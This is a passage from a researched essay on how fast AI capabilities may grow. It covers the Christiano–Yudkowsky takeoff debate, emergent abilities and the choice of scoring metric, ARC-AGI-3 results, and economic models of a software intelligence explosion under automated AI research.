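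Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A normal company would have had a sales department from the start, and its sales would have grown along with its products. Christiano argues that AI developers resemble the normal company. They want useful systems, so they will make any simple change that greatly increases usefulness as soon as they can, while the systems are still fairly weak.

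Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless for technology because they lack general intelligence, and no amount of training on separate tasks would give it to them. Building a nuclear plant requires so many unfamiliar skills that evolution could never have selected for each one. Humans learned them all with brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other. He conceded that the path would look somewhat different if engineers aimed for generality from the beginning. But he thought Christiano had pointed out this difference between evolution and engineering without working out what kind of progress it would produce.

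Ngo calls Christiano's answer the "changing selection pressures argument" and is disappointed that people have engaged so little with such an influential argument. His own critique of it moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and he calls the arguments on the subject speculative.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that fairly simple changes to an ape's brain could have huge effects. They disagree about whether AI developers will find the equivalent changes early. Christiano is right that developers, unlike evolution, look for useful abilities. But companies also optimise for what customers buy and what benchmarks measure, and the ability to run a long research project may add little to sales or benchmark scores until it works well.

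Training a language model is also somewhat like evolution. Much of the training rewards the model for predicting text, and abilities such as programming emerge as by-products, roughly as the ability to do physics did in human brains. Unlike evolution, though, developers can test each model for these by-products and change the training when they find a useful one. AI companies now want their models to do research, so they are unlikely to overlook this ability for long once it begins to appear.

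The evolutionary record is therefore good evidence that small changes in design can have enormous consequences. It is much weaker evidence that AI will become powerful as abruptly as humans did, because that conclusion also requires an improvement that developers can't find early, or one that is of little use until it is complete.

### Forecasts and events up to 2026

The two men tried to find a question on which their forecasts differed. This was difficult because both expect steady growth, though Yudkowsky expects sudden catastrophe to follow it. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard between 2022 and 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky's figure was at least 16%.

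Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached this standard in July 2025. Only Google had officially entered, and the organisers certified its result. According to a comment below Christiano's post, the prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had. If nothing else distinguishes them, the result doubles the weight of Yudkowsky's judgement relative to Christiano's. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If the AI systems had failed, he would have gained about an eighth of a bit. He also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

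That seems a large change given what happened, because an AI had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that Google's system had solved a "medium-hard" problem from the US olympiad two months before the 2025 competition, and that older models had come close. The problem Epoch AI classes as "brutal" remained unsolved, which fits Christiano's separate forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano underestimated how far AI would get in four years, but AI did not suddenly go from poor to excellent at these problems in July 2025.

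The bet was also a poor test of Christiano's theory, as he pointed out when he made it. Automated mathematics had no established trend to extrapolate, little investment from companies and little economic value, so the conditions under which he expects smooth progress were largely absent.

Christiano's forecast about programming was closer to the centre of the dispute. In 2021 OpenAI had just released Codex, an AI model that writes code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level and expected further jumps. Christiano considered it almost useless, but expected a series of slightly better coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming well before any takeoff. By 2026, as Chan and colleagues report, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and no runaway explosion had followed. This is the intermediate stage Christiano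 predicted. Yudkowsky's view also allowed for it, since he had said he would have no right to feel very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap in two years. But a forecast compatible with such different outcomes deserves less credit when one of them occurs.

Christiano did worse at forecasting competition between chip companies. He predicted that rivals would erode the profit margins of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and that its shares would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Five years later, Nvidia was still the dominant supplier. Its lead is a reason not to assume that heavy investment quickly removes a large technical advantage, though it doesn't imply that AI ability will jump.

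Yudkowsky also listed events that he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and world output doubling in four years. None of these had happened by late 2026, but Christiano never expected such salaries, and he thought the $10 trillion model would come only after people had faced the main dangers of AI. World output would have had to grow by about 19% a year to double between 2022 and 2026, and it grew much more slowly. Christiano's four-year doubling could still happen, though Yudkowsky doubts that the world will last long enough for it.

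## Steady scores and sudden success in chess engines and language models

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about which graph to look at. The same progress can appear as a straight line on one graph and a sudden jump on another, even when both are accurate. Chess is an especially clear example because an exact formula connects two of its scales.

### Chess ratings

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict their results. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

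E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half.

| Rating gap | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| −200 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% |
| 0 | even | 50% |
| +200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A program that gains 50 rating points a year, roughly the pace of the best programs since the 1980s, takes sixteen years to go from 400 points below a fixed opponent to 400 points above. A year's progress raises the program's expected score by a third of a percentage point when it is 800 points behind, too little for anyone to notice, but by seven percentage points when the two are evenly matched.

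Chess programs actually took roughly two decades to go from losing to world champions to beating them reliably. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, won both of his games against the computer Deep Thought in 1989, but lost a match to its successor Deep Blue in 1997. In 2006 a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to the program Deep Fritz without winning a game. These matches were too short to show exactly when the programs' expected score passed 9% or 91%. Their ratings rose fairly regularly. AI Impacts identifies one discontinuity in the record of the best programs, in 2007, equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress, which is well short of the ten-year jumps it considers rare.

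The same record can be described in a third way, by players' strength. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of this more basic quantity, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. A gain of 50 points a year therefore multiplies strength by about 1.33 each year. Chess programs have improved linearly in rating, exponentially in strength, and along an S-shaped curve in their results against any one person.

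### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected test results for several families of models and plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

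"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of tasks on which scores jumped as models were scaled up. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

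Extrapolation can fail badly, as it did with the Word in Context test, which requires a model to judge how a word is used in context. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM, a later model of similar design, passed the test after its developers increased its training computation about tenfold.

But the horizontal axis of these graphs is logarithmic, so a rise that looks vertical can span a tenfold increase in computation. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months, so an ability that looks sudden on the graph can develop more gradually in time.

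*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric produces most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability q. It gets the whole answer right with probability q^5, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − q). As q rises from 50% to 75% to 90%, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 24% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls linearly, from 2.5 to 1.25 to 0.5.

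They tested this on GPT-3 models by scoring the same answers in two ways. As the models got larger, the share of perfect answers jumped, while the number of errors fell smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got answers completely right more often than chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two metrics, both of which give either full marks or none. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the score reflected how much probability the model gave to the right answer.

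Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and for six tasks they showed that the models' predictions improved while the test score stayed flat. They added that the gradual improvement did not let anyone predict when the score would rise sharply. A smooth curve helps a forecaster only if the forecaster also knows how it translates into success at the task.

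### A hundred steps in a row

If a long task has 100 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 100. That is 0.003% at 90% accuracy, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it would more than double the chance of completing the whole task.

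Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model with accuracy q per step completes tasks of ln(s)/ln(q) steps with a success rate of s. For a success rate of 50%, the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The table assumes that the error rate halves every year.

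| Year | Errors per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 27 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 55 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 111 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 221 | 73% |

If the error rate per step halves every year, accuracy per step improves by less each year, which looks like diminishing returns. The length of task a model can complete grows exponentially, as METR's time horizon has done. Success on the 100-step task follows an S-shaped curve, like results in chess. Most of the rise takes about three years, so compounding alone does not make the change sudden. If the error rate halved every month, the same rise would take about three months.

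The assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Almost all of the models got the first step right nearly every time, but when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of the runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would not reach that failure rate until step 69. The models also made more mistakes when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers.

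Reasoning before answering largely fixed this problem, while making models larger did not. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. A single change in method can therefore lengthen the tasks a model can complete far more than a year of ordinary improvement in accuracy.

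Error correction could have a similarly large effect. If a system with 90% accuracy per step learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 99%. Its success rate on the 100-step task would rise from 0.003% to 37%, even though its first attempts at each step would be no more accurate.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later research has found jumps that remain under better metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes jumps caused by the metric from those in which a model forms a new mechanism.

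In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times with different random starting points and orders of the training data. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on how badly a model predicted the worst digit of each answer.

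As the models got larger, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. AI companies usually train only one flagship model of a given size, so if the chance of learning a skill rises from 20% to 40% to 60% over three models, a company might well see two failures and then a success. The jump in what its models can do would be real, even though the odds improved steadily. However, Zhao and colleagues also found a true threshold, a minimum size below which none of the models learned the skill.

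Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what happens inside a model at such a moment, using small language models saved at many points during training. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then shot up between one saved version and the next. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump.

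The timing of the jump varied randomly between training runs, but larger models reached it earlier on average. It coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier parts of a text to use. The repetition task needs at least two kinds of head, one to keep track of the preceding token and another to copy a token from earlier in the text. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability. The heads are complements, so the ability appears only once all the necessary heads are in place.

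These experiments show that steady training can produce a sudden ability with no change in the algorithm or the chips. But the models were tiny and the skills were narrow. If a large model learns thousands of such skills at different times, the jumps average out and its overall performance rises smoothly. A sudden gain in general ability would require the model to learn many skills at about the same time, or to learn one skill on which many others depend. Baherwani and colleagues did not find a skill like that, but they were not looking for one.

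### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The clearest recent test of these ideas comes from the unfamiliar puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In March the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the version of the test meant for comparing companies. Over the same period, the ECI rose at about its usual yearly rate.

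The scoring rule is part of the explanation. For each completed level, the score is the number of actions a typical successful human needed, divided by the number the AI needed, then squared. An AI that completed every level would score 100% if it used as many actions as the human, 25% if it used twice as many, and 4% if it used five times as many. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the test stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions. An AI that played the first of five levels perfectly in every game, and got no further, would score under 7%.

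Progress across three successive OpenAI models looks much steadier when their scores are converted into odds, as in chess. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The first step added about 7 percentage points and the second about 55, but each multiplied the odds by about 20, which corresponds to roughly 520 Elo points. The score is not really a probability, and three models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that Astra's result need not mean that progress suddenly accelerated between the last two models. Progress may still have been fast, since a chess program would need about ten years to gain 520 points at its usual pace.

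The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one company to keep comparisons fair.

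ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long records. At the "low" reasoning-effort setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different harnesses.

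This is a small example of a missing component. Sol could already reason well enough to triple its score on the public games, but it lacked a working memory, which two changes of settings supplied. Other additions help only in particular cases. A harness that researchers built by hand raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

The scoring rule and the harness don't fully explain the sudden success. ARC Prize had expected AI models to go through a stage of solving the games with far more actions than people need. Instead, once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. So models seem to come to understand a game fairly abruptly, regardless of how their play is scored. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in the abilities of the best models.

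The ECI gives a different impression because it combines many tests, so a leap on one has little effect on the total. ARC Prize designed the games to be easy for people and hard for AI, so the first scores came from the flat beginning of the curve. Scores on such a test are likely to rise steeply at some point, even if AI improves steadily. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that an important skill can arrive within months, but weak evidence that AI progress as a whole has jumped.

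### Measures that go to infinity together

The shape of a curve depends so much on the scale that it can be hard to tell whether AI is heading for an explosion, but Ord shows that this problem is only partly serious for singular growth. He calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Chess strength and chess rating are similar in this sense, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. If one of them became infinite on a certain date, so would the other.

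The growth exponent p is less robust because it depends on the scale used. If a program's strength grows exponentially, p is 1 for its strength and 0 for its rating, which rises by the same number of points each year. Anyone who reports an estimate of p therefore has to say which quantity it describes.

Other pairs of measures are not similar. Ord's example is a machine's mean time between failures and its reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right. Suppose the error rate falls by two percentage points a year, from 10% to zero. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, 17, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite after five years. This is singular growth, yet it is produced by reliability rising in a straight line from 90% to 100%, which is physically possible.

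Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean an AI could do the kinds of tasks METR uses perfectly, however long they were. But the AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another AI might solve much harder problems. Unlimited effective compute would not guarantee general intelligence either, since AI training currently works best where a computer can check the answers. So a steep curve in one of these measures does not establish an intelligence explosion, even if it really does go to infinity.

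### When a threshold is real

Some thresholds exist in the real world as well as in tests. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, even if every other digit is right. *LEAD* (2026) gives the example of translating proofs into formal language, where the plan may be easy but small errors accumulate until the whole attempt fails. All-or-nothing scoring is more realistic for such tasks, and a smooth metric is mainly useful for predicting when success will come.

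Competition can make a threshold even sharper. If we ignore draws, a chess program rated 50 points below its opponent has about a 6% chance of winning a 100-game match, while one rated 50 points above has about a 91% chance. A program gaining 50 points a year on its opponent would go from the first position to the second in two years, but would take sixteen years to raise its expected score in a single game from 9% to 91%.

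Yet the gains may be gradual even when a task is worthless until it is finished, because a person can take over when the AI fails. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, and failed attempts have no value. If the AI succeeds with probability P, trying it first takes 1 + 10(1 − P) hours on average, so it saves time only if P is above 10%. With the success rates for 100 steps in the table above, the AI saves no time in year 2, but makes the work 1.2 times as fast in year 3, 1.8 times in year 4 and 2.7 times in year 5.

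The threshold becomes even less sharp when results are easy to check. At 90% accuracy per step, only about one in 38,000 attempts at the 100-step task succeeds, but 100,000 independent attempts have a 93% chance of including at least one success. If a computer can recognise that success, the threshold depends on the price of an attempt, which can fall steadily. Repeated attempts don't help if the AI has misunderstood the task, because they will all fail in the same way.

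A threshold stays sharp when checking the work takes almost as much effort as doing it, failures do serious harm and no person is ready to step in. Much of AI research is easier to check. A program either runs or crashes, and a short experiment can show whether a new training method helps without using much computing power, so AI can be useful for this work long before it is reliable. But in a project that takes months and a great deal of computing power, an early error of judgement may not come to light until the end. A company might reasonably keep people in charge of such projects until AI succeeds most of the time, and then hand many of them over to AI within a short period.

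## Fully automated AI software research

If a company handed all its AI research to AI systems and bought no more chips, its software could still improve. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. A small version of this loop already exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Whether a fully automated workforce would set off an explosion depends largely on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

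### The research equation

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, or how much useful work it gets out of each chip, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much discovery speeds up as research labour grows. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

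Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is E^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. If λ and β are both 1, software that is twice as efficient takes twice as many researchers to improve at the same percentage rate.

Full automation changes this because efficiency then determines the number of researchers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. E is therefore proportional to A, and the equation becomes

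dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant. This is the growth law from the chip example, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to be above 1.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and efficiency doubles. The company then has twice as many researchers, but further progress is 1.41 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.41. If β is 1.5 instead, progress becomes 2.83 times as hard, which outweighs the doubling of researchers, and the growth rate falls by about 30%.

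Ord calls this a model of a "labour explosion", because the researchers multiply without becoming cleverer. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Chan and colleagues consider a version in which A is the efficiency of training. More efficient training produces more capable researchers, not a larger number of them, so the equation holds only if a researcher's value rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

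### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical growth rates. If research labour and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find means that β is above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. But β may still be small compared with λ. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law, for example, corresponds to an r of about 5.

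Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's team counted all research spending, including equipment. An r for labour alone would be lower, and only labour multiplies when AI takes over research on a fixed stock of chips. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* also questions how much the historical pattern proves. When a product becomes too hard to improve, firms may switch to a new one with more room for improvement, so ideas can get harder to find for each product but not overall. AI researchers could similarly switch methods when one becomes too hard to improve.

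Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that the feedback loop in AI itself could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts their range for r at 1 to 4 and compares it with other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, while Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision (software that recognises what is in images). Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered three subfields of AI. The table gives these estimates alongside Tadepalli's own.

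| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the range for their third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Four of the five central values in the table are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but is far from establishing it.

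Estimates of r like Tadepalli's rely on little data. The efficiency of AI software grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by that of the second gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The 2.5 is an average of four estimates. One of them measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen, after subtracting hardware improvements. This is the most relevant of the four, because the computing power needed to run AI determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. Using it alone would raise r to 1.36, though it comes from a small set of models over a short period.

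When Tadepalli drew growth rates at random from the range of published evidence, r was above 1 in 56% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading such percentages as probabilities.

The estimates of r may be too high because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains over older designs when computing power is plentiful but relatively small gains when it is scarce. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore have been possible only because hardware was growing too. Davidson suggests that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. With a fixed stock of chips there would be no new scale, so he lowers his estimate of r.

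Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out better tools for AI systems and improvements made after the main training run. They also assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. If that is false, gains in AI ability add more to research than the equation accounts for.

Even the amount of past research labour is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. This count could miss relevant work in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts the estimate of r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise, so they call for experiments.

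### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with a recent estimate of how fast software is making training more efficient.

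| Doubling | Length | Total time | Efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 4 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 2.0 months | 12.5 months | 16 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14.0 months | 32 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17.2 months | 512 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the original pace takes about five weeks. Most of the change comes late, with fewer than four doublings in the first year, compared with 2.7 at the original pace, and more than five in the next five months. Observers could easily mistake the first year for a good year of ordinary progress.

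The 17-month estimate is proportional to the length of the first doubling, which is uncertain. Tadepalli's pooled figure for efficiency growth implies a doubling time of about nine months, which would raise the estimate to almost three years. The estimate is even more sensitive to r. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes about 10 months when r is 1.9, 26 months when r is 1.2 and 11 years when r is 0.7.

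A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers may duplicate each other's work. Both Ord and Tadepalli cap λ at 1. The high value may partly reflect growth in computing power, which would make the researchers look more productive than they were.

Changing λ affects the timetable even if r stays the same, because r determines whether progress accelerates and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Reducing λ and β in proportion, to 1 and 0.72, lengthens the 17 months to 23. With a λ of 0.6, a tenfold speed-up takes about three years and requires a millionfold gain in efficiency.

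Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research before reaching physical limits. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The 512-fold gain in the example is less than three orders of magnitude, so on this assumption physical limits would not stop it. However, r could fall below 1 well before efficiency reached those limits.

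The example is cautious in starting from today's pace of progress, because millions of AI researchers might replace a few thousand people. Even if λ were only 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large would immediately make discovery ten times as fast, unless something other than labour limited the pace.

### Waiting for new models

The third doubling in the example takes 2.6 months, and later ones are shorter. If training runs take three months or more, the company would discover improvements faster than it could build them into new models.

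This delay slows the acceleration but doesn't necessarily end it. Suppose the AI researchers work continuously but benefit from their discoveries only when a new model finishes training, once every three months. With λ and β as before, a 512-fold gain in efficiency takes about 27 months, compared with 17 without the delay and 40 at the original pace. Efficiency rises by about 40% in the first three-month period and more than threefold in the ninth, because each model incorporates a larger batch of discoveries than the one before.

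A company can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by adding shorter rounds of training or writing better code for running it. Chan and colleagues mention repeated improvements like these as a possible workaround, along with more efficient training, which lets a company reach a given level of ability sooner. They say it is unclear how far either can go. Using more efficient training to save time also means giving up a better model. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can either match its old model in a month and a half or spend three months training a better one.

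### The dispute over experiments

The simplest form of the research equation leaves out experiments, which can use a lot of computing power. If the stock of chips is fixed, a growing AI workforce might soon have far more ideas than it can test.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, the two are good substitutes. Researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them more carefully, and an explosion again requires r above 1. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and even unlimited labour can raise research effort only to a fixed ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce an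 explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute it for employees will buy much more computing power per employee. If halving the relative price doubles computing power per employee, σ is 1. A bigger response means a higher σ.

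Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computing power relative to wages would increase computing power per employee about sixfold, which suggests that labour can replace computing power quite easily.

For their other estimate, they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. The most informative experiments may have to be nearly as large as the training run of a leading model, and those runs have grown enormously. A company with ten times as many chips can't run more of these experiments if each one also needs ten times as many chips. This method gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

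The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing power became much cheaper, while a single experiment near the scale of the leading models became more expensive. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on computing power. Measured by the falling price of computing power, this suggests that they were substituting it for labor. Measured by the rising price of experiments, it suggests that they could not easily use labor instead.

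Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The one based on raw computing power uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and it did. The version based on experiments assumes that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on computing power for research as on training, the ratio that The Information, a technology news site, had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This very rough assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run had hardly changed in a decade. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

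Even if labour and computing power are complements, the ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up software progress may be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the case where σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. If the two carry equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

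| σ | Greatest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A ceiling of 30 allows only a short surge. Suppose efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when research effort suddenly rises 32-fold and stays there, with λ and β both equal to 1. The next five doublings take a little over six months instead of almost two years. By then, new ideas are 32 times as hard to find, and growth is back to its starting rate and still falling. This would just about count as an intelligence explosion if the term means making years of advances in months, but the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

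One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither limits the other, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out by assuming that researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest training runs. Such an experiment takes the same share of the company's chips however efficient the software becomes.

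The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but some methods work well only at large scale. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the size, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments. A one-off gain like this doesn't change whether an explosion occurs in Whitfill and Wu's model. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs, they could keep increasing the number of experiments without new chips.

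Another reply is that computing power per researcher has already changed by several orders of magnitude. If computing power and researchers were strong complements, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now. This objection is reasonable for raw computing power but weaker for large experiments, whose number may not have grown much.

### Useful work for a million researchers

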